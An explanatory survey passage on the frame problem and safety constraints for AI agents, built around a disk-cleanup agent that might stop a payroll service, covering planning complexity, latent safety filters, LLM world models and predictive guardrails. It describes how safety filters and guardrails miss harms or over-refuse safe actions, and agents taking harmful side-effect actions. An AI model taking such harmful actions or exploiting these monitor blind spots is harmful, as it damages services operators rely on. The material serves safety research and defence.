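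Lormand suggests in a note that a system might switch to a more careful mode when the stakes are high, explicitly checking conditions it would otherwise take for granted, and that nobody could fault it for doing so. But R1D1 was also being careful, and the bomb went off while it was still checking.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version of the frame problem the "loosest and grandest" of all, though they think the concerns behind it are worth addressing. For a listed constraint, the agent needs to know whether a particular action can change a particular fluent, which is a much narrower question than Fodor's. Searching back from payroll will quickly find any recorded connection, such as an occasional need for the tape drive. Fodor's worry then applies mainly to the person building the model, who has to decide which connections to look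 for.

### Finding a plan and checking one

Searching for a plan, by contrast, can become impractical as the number of files grows. With n files, the disk example has 2n + 1 fluents and so 2²ⁿ⁺¹ states. Three files give 128 states, while 30 files give about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A program that examined a billion states a second would need about 73 years to examine all the states for 30 files.

The agent can't reach most of those states. If 29 of the 30 files are already on tape and the agent can only copy and delete, it can reach about 2.1 billion states, which the same program could examine in two seconds. The total number of states is therefore a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, which complexity theory measures more carefully.

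*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists generally assume that no method solves all of them quickly.

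The first of the proof's two parts shows that limited memory is enough. Bylander used a program that decides whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another. It tries every possible state as a halfway point, then applies the same test to each half. With 61 fluents there are 2⁶¹ possible states, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it needs at most 2⁶¹ steps. About 61 halvings are therefore enough, and the program stores only about 61 states at once. But it may have to try all 2.3 × 10¹⁸ states as halfway points at every stage.

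Bylander showed that STRIPS planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating each step of an arbitrary computer with limited memory into a planning action. A plan then exists exactly when the computer's program reaches the desired result, so a fast planner for every STRIPS problem could be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

Simplifying the actions helps little. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, and asking for a plan of at most k steps is no easier. The version with one precondition and one effect is at least as hard as NP-complete problems, but Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that nobody knows whether it is harder.

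Bylander also considered models that infer indirect effects from general rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". Planning with such rules is PSPACE-complete even if actions have no preconditions and only one direct effect each. Causal rules make a model easier to write and maintain, but not easier to plan with.

These results are about whole families of problems, and a particular disk may be easy. Bylander found that planning is fast when every precondition requires some fact to be true and every action changes just one fact. The three-file example meets these conditions if the builder turns the constraints into preconditions, so that an item must be on tape before it can be deleted and cache can't be deleted at all. Each remaining action changes one fact, and the goal is that paper is gone from the disk. Bylander's method for this family first uses actions that make facts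 true and then actions that make facts false. In this example, it copies first and deletes afterwards, which is the safe plan. A command that moved files from one disk to another would change two facts at once, so adding it would take the problem outside the family.

Checking a proposed action takes much less computation. Weld and Etzioni's test needs only a few comparisons per action, and a program can check a whole plan one action at a time. In his notes on Dennett, McCarthy suggests separating the checking of actions from proposing them. His "Missouri Program" only checks the reasoning behind a proposed action, while a separate heuristic mechanism proposes it. He warns that even the checker would not be easy to build.

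This division is useful to someone enforcing a constraint because the proposals can come from anywhere, including a person or an unreliable program. If the search for a plan takes too long, the disk stays full, but payroll keeps running.

### What each shortcut gives up

A quick check of the next action can miss a harm that takes several steps to appear. With many causal rules, even one action may have a long chain of effects. A builder can reduce the reasoning time in several ways.

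| Method | Work beforehand | Work when the agent must decide | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed hazard list | a long search, done once | look up the action | accuracy after the system changes |
| Bounded look-ahead | none | simulate a fixed number of steps | warning of later harms |
| Coarse model, refined on demand | build a cautious model | add detail where it blocks a plan | a predictable finishing time |

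For the disk, a hazard list needs only two entries: the agent may never delete cache, and it may delete any other item only if that item is on tape. The list is just as short for 1,000 files, and the builder can take all night to work it out. But if someone later changes payroll so that it reads old.log, the list will be wrong.

Dennett made a similar criticism of *scripts*, which are stored descriptions of what a program should expect in familiar situations. He saw them as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems an agent is likely to meet. Scripts work while the world matches them. When it doesn't, the program follows its routine as rigidly as an insect, and a designer has to patch each failure by hand. A hazard list needs similar maintenance, but the builder can make it fail more safely by treating any command not on the list as unchecked and rebuilding the list whenever payroll's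 configuration changes.

Bounded look-ahead uses the current model, so it can catch a harm that an old list misses. If the agent considers every alternative, the time it takes rises steeply with each added step. With 30 files there are 60 possible actions, and a program that checks a million sequences a second needs about 0.2 seconds for all sequences of three actions, 13 minutes for five, and 13 hours for six. Look-ahead also misses harms that occur beyond its limit. For example, if payroll reads cache only at midnight and the agent deletes cache at noon, payroll will still be running after the next action, and perhaps after the next ten.

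But the agent can compare many plans over a few steps and then simulate only the one it prefers until after midnight, since following a single plan requires no branching. This works if the model includes the midnight job.

A coarse model over-approximates what can happen, and the agent refines it only where a possible false alarm blocks its plan. If the model treats every deletion as a threat to payroll, the agent needs to examine only the file `paper`, not the other 999. If time runs out halfway, the agent may have no plan, but it won't have a harmful one that it believes is safe. However, nobody can predict how many refinements the agent will need.

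### When time runs out

Any of these methods may run out of time before reaching a verdict, so the agent needs a rule for whether to refuse, ask or act when that happens. The builder should choose the rule in advance, since an agent that had to decide for itself when to stop reasoning would face Hamlet's problem again.

An agent that refuses to act leaves its task undone. That does little harm if the disk can stay 95% full until tomorrow. But R2D1 in effect refused to act, and it lost its battery. Suppose the disk has 5 GB free, a log file grows by 1 GB an hour, and payroll stops when the disk is full. If the agent does nothing, payroll will still stop in five hours.

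Asking the operator slows the agent down and takes up their time, and it works only if the operator is available and knows the answer. The agent must also ask early enough to act on the reply. If the operator may take two hours to reply and the safe plan takes half an hour, the agent has to send its question at least two and a half hours before the deadline, even if it hasn't finished reasoning.

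Acting gives up the guarantee. Let p be the probability that the unchecked action does harm, H the cost of that harm, and W the cost of waiting. Acting is better than waiting only if

p · H < W

If stopping payroll is 100 times as bad as leaving the disk too full for another hour, an agent choosing between acting now and waiting an hour should act only if p, the probability that acting will stop payroll, is below 1%. But the agent has just failed to work out p. The builder can avoid relying on p by setting a default for each kind of action, such as allowing actions the agent can undo and blocking the rest.

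The agent can also split a plan at the deadline. Copying paper to tape destroys nothing as long as the tape has room, so the agent could make the copy while it waits for the operator to approve the deletion.

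## Checking whether a learned model keeps the safety-relevant facts

Anyone can read a hand-written model and see whether it mentions payroll. A *latent world model* learns from recordings of what an agent observed and did. It is harder to inspect because it represents each situation as a *latent state*, a list of unlabeled numbers, so the builder has to test whether those numbers encode the facts a constraint depends on.

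### How a model learns persistence

A latent world model has two main parts. An *encoder* E turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a latent state z = E(o). The *latent dynamics* f predict the next latent state z′ = f(z, a) from the current one and an action a. A planner can apply f repeatedly to simulate a plan without producing any images.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the model did on the recordings. In one common design, a decoder D also turns latent states back into images. A simplified loss for one recorded step is

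‖D(zₜ) − oₜ‖² + ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

The first term is large when the decoder can't rebuild the image from the latent state. The second is large when the predicted latent state differs from the one the encoder computes from the next image. Some designs have no decoder, so they have no first term.

A learned model is trained on recordings instead of being given frame axioms. In most recordings, most things stay the same from one step to the next, so predicting no change is usually right, and training makes that the model's default. It has to learn the exceptions from the recordings too. If nobody deletes cache in any of them, the recordings contain no evidence that deleting it stops payroll.

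Even when the recordings contain the effect, the loss determines whether the model learns it. Suppose the agent observes a screen of one million pixels, 100 of which form payroll's status light. Getting the light wrong affects only 0.01% of the pixels, so a model with limited capacity may achieve a lower loss by representing something else. A loss without a decoder can penalize the omission even less, because the dynamics never have to predict a fact that the encoder has dropped.

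### Models that only need to predict reward

Some researchers regard dropping facts as an advantage. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should model only what its planning will use.

Their definition needs two ingredients. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. A function v gives each state a number, such as the total reward the agent can expect from there. The *Bellman operator* T_π updates v by looking one step ahead:

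T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · v(s′)]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, a is the action π chooses, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if both give the same T_π v for every π and v in those sets. Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models. If the sets include every policy and function, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

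A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), loosens the condition. A model only has to give each policy in a given set its true value, meaning the total discounted reward that the policy earns. Many different models can meet this condition, even when the set contains every policy. If a model values every policy correctly, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. But the model may assign arbitrary dynamics to features of the state that never affect the values.

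In the disk example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that begins with usage below 90%, γ is 0.9, and policies depend only on which items are on the disk. In one model, deleting cache stops payroll. In a second, nothing can stop payroll, and in a third, it stops and restarts at random. All three models give deleting cache and then waiting a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and the safe plan a value of 8.1, because it takes one step longer. A planner using any of them will therefore prefer deleting cache. That plan is best only in terms of the reward, which doesn't depend on payroll.

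The two models are no longer equivalent once the reward depends on payroll. If the agent loses 5 for each step that begins with payroll stopped, deleting cache is worth −36 in the first model and still 9 in the second. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its loss function penalises errors in predicting the reward, a safety cost, and the future total of each. This forces the model to keep whatever the cost depends on, but someone has to supply the cost for every recorded step.

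The gap also exists in practice. The 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, training MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, amounts to reducing an error of this kind.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, distinguish *task sufficiency* from *safety sufficiency*. Two histories may predict the same reward yet differ in a fact the agent needs to choose a safe action. The survey describes what each family of models may miss:

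| Family | What it predicts | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state-space models | compact latent states and rewards | hazards that the encoder compresses away or merges with harmless states |
| Value-equivalent models | rewards and values | facts and outcomes that don't matter to the task |
| Generative models | images or video | causal and physical errors behind realistic pictures |
| Object-based and spatial models | objects, movements and occupied space | rare or hidden objects |
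| Combined world-and-action models | the future together with an action or a score | errors that the predictor and the evaluator share |

Average prediction error does not reliably reveal these omissions. The survey therefore proposes singling out *decision-critical* errors, which change a safety-relevant decision such as which plans are allowed or which is safest. Predicting 87.5% disk usage after the safe plan when the true figure is 87% affects no such decision, but wrongly predicting that payroll will still work after the cache is lost changes which plan the agent picks.

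### Whether capable agents must model everything

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. This gives some reason to expect that a sufficiently capable agent's model would have no such gaps.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, and either-or combinations of these sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the agent's choices of action determine an estimate of the probability P that a given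 action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent receives either-or goals whose two halves are incompatible. The agent's first action shows which half it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices determine P. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents learned to handle longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

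The bound doesn't guarantee that rare harms can be detected. When n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error for an action with a 1% chance of causing damage can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's behaviour may be consistent with the damage being impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to learn improbable transitions.

An agent does not need to learn a fact on which none of its goals depends. The theorem does not address this case, because its goals cover every set of states and so some of them concern payroll. But if an agent's goals mention only which items are on the disk, a policy that ignores payroll can achieve all of them as reliably as possible. That policy is the same whether or not deleting cache stops payroll, so nobody could recover the link from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues use an argument of this form to show that agents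 with only immediate goals need no world model.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that can only copy and delete can't return to a state in which cache exists after deleting it, so the theorem doesn't apply to the disk. It excludes every environment with irreversible changes, and safety constraints are often about such changes. The result doesn't show what an agent must learn if it can't see the whole state, or that an agent consults its model before acting.

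It gives some reason to expect that an agent trained on many kinds of goals, including keeping services running, will learn more about side effects than one trained only to free disk space. The builder still has to check whether the model keeps the facts that a particular constraint depends on.

### Filters that read the latent state

A *latent safety filter* uses the world model to block dangerous actions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced it for failures that are easy to recognise but hard to write as equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

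People first label recorded observations as safe or failed. From these labels, a program trains a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z represents a failure. It then computes a *safety value* V, which for predictable dynamics satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))}

V is the lowest value of ℓ that the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. Suppose payroll reads cache only at midnight. If the agent deletes cache at noon and cannot restore it, ℓ stays positive for now, but V becomes negative immediately.

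While the agent works, the filter predicts the latent state that the next proposed action would produce. If V is high enough in that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V. In practice, reinforcement learning approximates V from situations that the world model simulates.

Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. Pulling up the bottom of the bag too fast makes a spill unavoidable before any Skittles have fallen out, so a filter that waited for a visible spill would act too late. In their quantitative tests, the filter reduced an imitation-trained policy's failures by 63.6%. They caution that, even with a perfect solution for V, the robot would avoid failure only "in its representation of the world".

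### Hot wax and hidden rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave robots filters whose world models lacked a relevant fact. An engineer who includes temperature among a model's variables can at least record that its value is uncertain, but a latent state learned from colour images may not represent temperature at all.

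A learned model can fail to track a safety constraint in two ways. In an *estimation gap*, observations don't show whether the constraint is being violated now. In a *prediction gap*, observations show a violation after it happens, but the model can't reliably predict it from them. Suppose an agent must keep payroll running. If its screen never shows whether payroll is running, it has an estimation gap. If the screen shows payroll's status but not which file payroll reads, it has a prediction gap.

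To test the first, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which a person moved the pan up and down. The ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only colour images failed to lift it in 85% of them.

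The second test used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. One model used only camera images, which showed spilled grains but not the bottle's contents. The other also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which gave some indication of the contents. Both learned from 650 recordings, half with an empty bottle. The robot then poured from a full bottle 50 times. The camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one, while the model with touch did so once.

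Before deploying a filter, a builder can test for an estimation gap by measuring *mutual information*, which is how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Kim and colleagues estimated H(Y | X) by training a linear classifier, or *probe*, to predict the label from the encoder's output. Dividing the reduction in uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives a score between 0 and 1. For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, 87% against 97%, because a probe that always answers "safe" is usually right when most examples are safe.

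The estimate is a lower bound, so a low score could also mean that the information is present in a form a linear probe can't extract. A high score doesn't guarantee a safe filter. Camera images of the rice scored 0.96 because they clearly show whether a spill has occurred, but the filter that used them was dangerously optimistic.

A prediction gap therefore needs a different test. The researchers gave each model three steps of a recording, had it predict the next 16 without further observations, and compared its safety verdicts with what happened. The two rice models looked almost equally good overall, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. When the wax models disagreed, the one with infrared was right about 94% of the time.

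Kim and colleagues also looked for ways to let the robot work with only the colour camera. For the wax, they trained a model that received colour images but had to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information was 0.15, no higher than before, because the camera still couldn't detect heat. The filter probably worked because the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, even though it hadn't learned exactly how hot the wax was. This filter intervened earlier than the infrared filter and at much more variable temperatures.

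For the rice, they kept the model unchanged and adjusted the threshold at which the filter intervened. They set it using *conformal prediction*, which calculates a threshold from the scores of recorded failures, so that the filter would let through about 12% of spills. To meet that target, the camera-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability above 2%, while the filter with touch could allow up to 24%.

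| | Full bottle: robot poured | Empty bottle: robot poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters now stopped most spills, but the camera-only one also blocked 82% of the harmless pours. In these controlled tasks, the researchers knew what information was missing. They expect such gaps to be harder to find in more complex settings.

### Situations that share a latent state

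Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show why a filter may have to refuse safe actions. If the encoder merges two states, and an action is harmful in one but safe in the other, a filter that sees only the latent state and the action must either allow the action where it is harmful or refuse it where it is safe, whatever classifier is placed on top of the encoder.

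When an encoder merges two states that differ in a safety-relevant fact, a better encoder can separate them only if their observations differ. If the observations are identical, as with hot and cool wax that look the same, every encoder will merge the states, and the agent needs another sensor.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem from recordings by grouping similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*, because two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same numbers. The *overlap* is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one harmful action.

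This share is also the smallest proportion of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it gives one answer per cell and lets no recorded harm through. To prove it, let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ harmful ones. The filter has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and it thereby refuses all the safe actions in those cells. The proportion of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

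(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

Suppose one cell contains 38 safe deletions and two harmful ones, while the other cells contain 60 safe deletions and no harmful ones. To refuse both harmful deletions, the filter must also refuse 38 of the 98 safe ones, or 39%. If a better encoder separated 36 of the safe deletions from the other four deletions in that cell, the filter would have to refuse only two of the 98 safe ones, or 2%.

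The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If each cell holds only one recorded action, the overlap is zero even when the encoder has dropped safety-relevant facts. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but a single value is weak evidence of what an encoder keeps. A trained classifier can also distinguish cases within a cell, so a real filter may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

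### Where to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the measure to compare three designs. In the first, the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns from the labels afterwards. In the second, the world model also learns from the labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and adds a separate encoder that learns only from the labels.

In the test, a planner steered a ball through a maze containing a block. The block was visible in the camera images, and its position changed from episode to episode. An action counted as harmful if it made the ball hit the block or a wall. The researchers used conformal prediction to set each filter to accept about 2% of harmful actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was harmful in one scene and safe in the other.

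| | Classifier added afterwards | Labels in the model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Harms caused by the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner without a filter also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% for the planner with the separate encoder.

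The first world model retained almost no information about the block, although the block was in every image it received. Its filter still met the 2% target for harmful actions overall, but it accepted 15% of the harms that the block caused. The guarantee is an average over all kinds of harm, so a filter can satisfy it and still be bad at preventing the kind an operator cares about most. For a disk agent, the overall error rate could be low even if the filter never detected harm to payroll.

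The advantage of the separate encoder is large here, but the evidence comes from one maze and one world model. The first two designs were each trained only once, and the second might have done better if its loss had given the labels more weight. The agent with the separate encoder also hit walls in 6% of episodes, compared with at most 1% for the other two designs. The separate encoder learns only what its labels cover, so a new constraint needs new labels.

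*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) addresses that last problem by letting a user specify a constraint while the robot is in use, with an image of the situation to avoid. The filter then keeps the robot away from similar latent states. But similarity in the original latent space often didn't match what people meant by a similar failure. The researchers had to train an additional component to bring out the relevant features, so somebody still had to decide beforehand what kinds of features might matter.

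The scene pairs are probably the easiest part of this work to reuse. To check whether a model keeps `on_tape(paper)`, a builder can prepare pairs of observations that differ only in that fact and see whether the latent state changes. In the maze, the first encoder produced almost identical latent states for the two scenes in a pair.

### Outside the training data

An encoder may keep every relevant fact while the latent dynamics still predict wrongly, especially in situations that the recordings don't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without any examples of a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. For actions that would take the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the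 car drive in.

One remedy is to train several predictors on the same recordings and have the agent treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. This reverses the default assumption that facts persist, much as marking a fluent "unknown" does in a hand-written model. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, this method reduced failures from 30% with an ordinary latent filter to 20%, but increased timeouts from 1% of attempts to 8%.

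Predictors trained on the same recordings can also make the same false prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions still agreed there, and the car crashed. Similarly, if someone reconfigures payroll to read old.log, every predictor trained on earlier recordings will predict that deleting old.log is harmless.

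Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. When the two differ, the filter uses the lowest safety value it finds in a range of latent states around its next prediction. With this filter, the car steered away in time. In a test where a real robot arm had to throw a tomato into a bin while its world model received delayed images, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter.

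This method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That works for a car that drifts a little further than expected at each step, but it is too late if the first mistake is deleting a file that payroll needs. Like the monitor Ammann proposes, the method also misses errors in anything it doesn't track, such as payroll if the encoder has dropped it.

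## Using language models to predict side effects

A *language model* is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Its training text describes many dependencies that a builder might forget to write down, such as services that stop when someone deletes their cache. The language model might therefore supply the missing link between cache and payroll.

Developers use language models to predict side effects in two ways. The language model can write an explicit model of the situation for a planner to search, or it can predict the consequences of each action itself, just before the agent acts. People can inspect and test a written model beforehand, but the planner can't account for anything the language model left out. Predicting before each action lets the language model use whatever is on the screen then, but it takes computing time at every step, and the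 agent may disregard the predictions.

### Models that run but leave something out

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five language models can turn descriptions of situations into formal world models. The 44 scenarios include 10 small environments for testing the scoring program, 9 games, 11 open-ended situations about matters such as scarce resources, and 14 situations that depend on local customs. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each result, and what each player would observe.

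The researchers had reference models for the nine games. Each language model tried three times to model each game, which produced 135 models. Of these, 134 passed an automatic audit that checked whether the model ran and was consistent, for instance whether its probabilities added up to 1.

A second program then compared each model with its reference, up to three moves from the start. It matched up players, states and actions first, so that different names wouldn't count as differences. *Coverage* C is the share of the reference's structure that the model reproduces, and *precision* P is the share of the model's structure that the reference supports. The score combines them:

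F1 = 2CP / (C + P)

The mean F1 was only 0.366, and just 28 models matched their reference exactly. The language models had to answer without first reasoning step by step, which may have lowered the scores.

An audit of this kind checks only whether the parts of a model fit together, so it can't find an omission. Suppose a language model writes a PDDL model of the disk and leaves out `running(payroll)`. Every action still has proper preconditions and effects, so the PDDL model passes. A model of an office dispute could also pass while leaving out one of the people affected.

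Djaffal and colleagues found omissions mainly in the open-ended situations, where four of the five language models had coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38. In the games, the language models more often added things. Claude Opus 5 added bid amounts that one game's instructions ruled out, and expanded a small game to 101 states. A planner using such a model may choose a plan that depends on an impossible move.

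A good model can still get a low score, because F1 also penalises harmless differences in granularity. If one model represents copying a file as a single step and another splits it into opening the tape and writing to it, their structures differ even if they represent every danger the same way. One of the hand-written test models scored only 0.68, mainly because it branched more finely than its reference. On some games all five language models diverged from the reference, which the researchers take as a sign that several descriptions were reasonable.

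The score also doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Suppose a simpler version counted only the effects of the disk's actions. A model that lacks only the effect on payroll, and so would let the agent stop payroll, has six of the seven effects. Its coverage is 6/7 and its precision is 1, so its F1 is 0.92. A model with all seven effects and seven harmless extras, such as changes to a list of recent files, has coverage of 1 and precision of 0.5, so its F1 is lower, at 0.67.

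A generated model must be sufficient for the constraint it is used to check. The researchers plan to compare models by bisimulation and to evaluate the plans the models produce, but they haven't done either yet. Meanwhile, a builder can test a generated model the same way as a hand-written one, by searching for a plan that breaks each requirement, though this catches only harms already included in an operator's effects.

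Small changes in a description can also change which outcomes a world model contains. In one scenario, someone complains anonymously about a manager and gives no evidence. When the researchers set it in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which a robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When they set it in a Native American context in the United States, the model had a chain of 16 states. They have not yet established whether such differences are unjustified. But a side-effect penalty such as relative reachability depends on which states the model contains, so it could change with the setting.

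### Keeping track of what has changed

A planner with a world model updates the state mechanically after each action, but a language model that predicts consequences itself has to track the state in words.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability in eight domains from planning competitions, translated into English. A planner generated sequences of up to 19 actions, and a logic program computed which facts held after each action. The questions asked, for example, which facts were true of an object or which actions were possible.

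For some questions, the researchers added rules that produce indirect effects, the subject of the classical ramification problem. In a world of stacked blocks, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Moving one block can therefore make the block beneath it clear, and perhaps stable, even though neither change is part of the move's description.

When these questions asked for a list of facts, GPT-4o got none right and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 18.4% right (seven of 38). Both did better on true-or-false questions, averaging 57% to 86% depending on the model and the number of actions, but guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o often left out indirect effects even though its instructions stated the rules. As the sequences grew longer in the questions without these rules, all the models tested became less accurate about facts that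 no action could change.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the samples for indirect effects were small. *ProRAC* also found wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key and corrected those it could identify before using the benchmark.

*ProRAC* splits the task into simpler steps. A language model first extracts the starting state, the actions and the question. Then, in a separate call for each action, it checks whether the action is possible and writes out the complete new state. Finally, it answers the question from the last state. In one domain, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the effects of actions from 52% to 100%. In another, where the starting state included a long list of which places were connected, GPT-4o's accuracy on whole states fell from 80% to 53%. Writing out the complete state after every action also means copying every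 fact that didn't change, which the fluent calculus avoids.

The researchers sorted the remaining errors by the classical problems they resemble:

- *Frame problem*: after an action, the language model changed facts about unrelated objects. On the disk, it might list old.log as missing after the agent deleted paper.
- *Ramification problem*: someone took a block off another and put it on the table. The language model recorded that the moved block was clear but missed that the block underneath was now clear too.
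- *Qualification problem*: the language model added a precondition of its own and wrongly judged a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini did this especially often.

The resemblance is only partial. Logicians struggled to state non-effects and preconditions concisely. Here, the prompt already contained each action's preconditions and effects, but the language model failed to apply them. Adding frame axioms to a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions will follow them.

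Newer models still have trouble predicting change. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators of an environment. With reasoning switched on, seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the resulting configuration correctly 99% to 100% of the time when an action left it unchanged, but only 19% to 25% of the time when the action changed it. The high scores on unchanged cases are weak evidence that the models understand persistence, because a program that always answered "no change" would score 100%. For a safety constraint, missing a change is also the more dangerous error, since the model may predict that payroll is still running after an action has stopped it.

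Results depend heavily on the task and on how much reasoning the model does. In *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about changing states, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at its highest reasoning setting ranged from 53.2 to 99.5. On one of the harder problem sets, Claude Opus 5 scored 54.8 at its highest setting and 26.8 at a medium one. The tasks differ from those in ActionReasoningBench, so the scores don't measure how much language models have improved at predicting indirect effects.

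### How predictive guardrails work

A *guardrail* is a separate check on an agent's actions. Most guardrails assess whether an action looks harmful when the agent proposes it. A *predictive guardrail* first predicts the action's consequences.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, give the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of the Python programming language to get one project running. This looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks package managers and important services that need the old version. Their guardrail works as follows:

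1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies and merges duplicates.
2. The agent proposes an action. A language model serving as the world model receives the action, the task, the policies, the agent's plan, a description of the screen and the most recent steps.
3. It writes one prediction of what will change on the screen and another of the longer-term consequences, such as an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove. It doesn't simulate the steps in between.
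4. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

If the disk agent proposes deleting cache, step 3 should predict that payroll will stop, and step 4 should match this prediction to a payroll policy. The explanation may then lead the agent to the safe plan. But if the language model doesn't connect cache with payroll, the score stays low and the agent deletes cache.

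In tests on a set of computer tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. The evidence about delayed harm is weaker, because the agent already complied on 93.2% of the tasks that tested for it without a guardrail. SafePred and a general safety warning in the prompt each raised that to 100%, but with the warning the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues also found that less capable language models, when used as predictors, often classed reasonable exploration as high risk.

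*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly dangerous ones, such as a request to forward all verification codes to a stranger. For each action the agent then proposes, it uses the current screenshot to predict the next screen in words, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent can't look for a safer way to complete it.

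The predictor correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. Yu and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict screen changes without the extra safety examples. It predicted screens slightly better than the general model it was based on but was worse at detecting harmful sequences of actions, which shows that a model can predict a change without identifying it as harmful.

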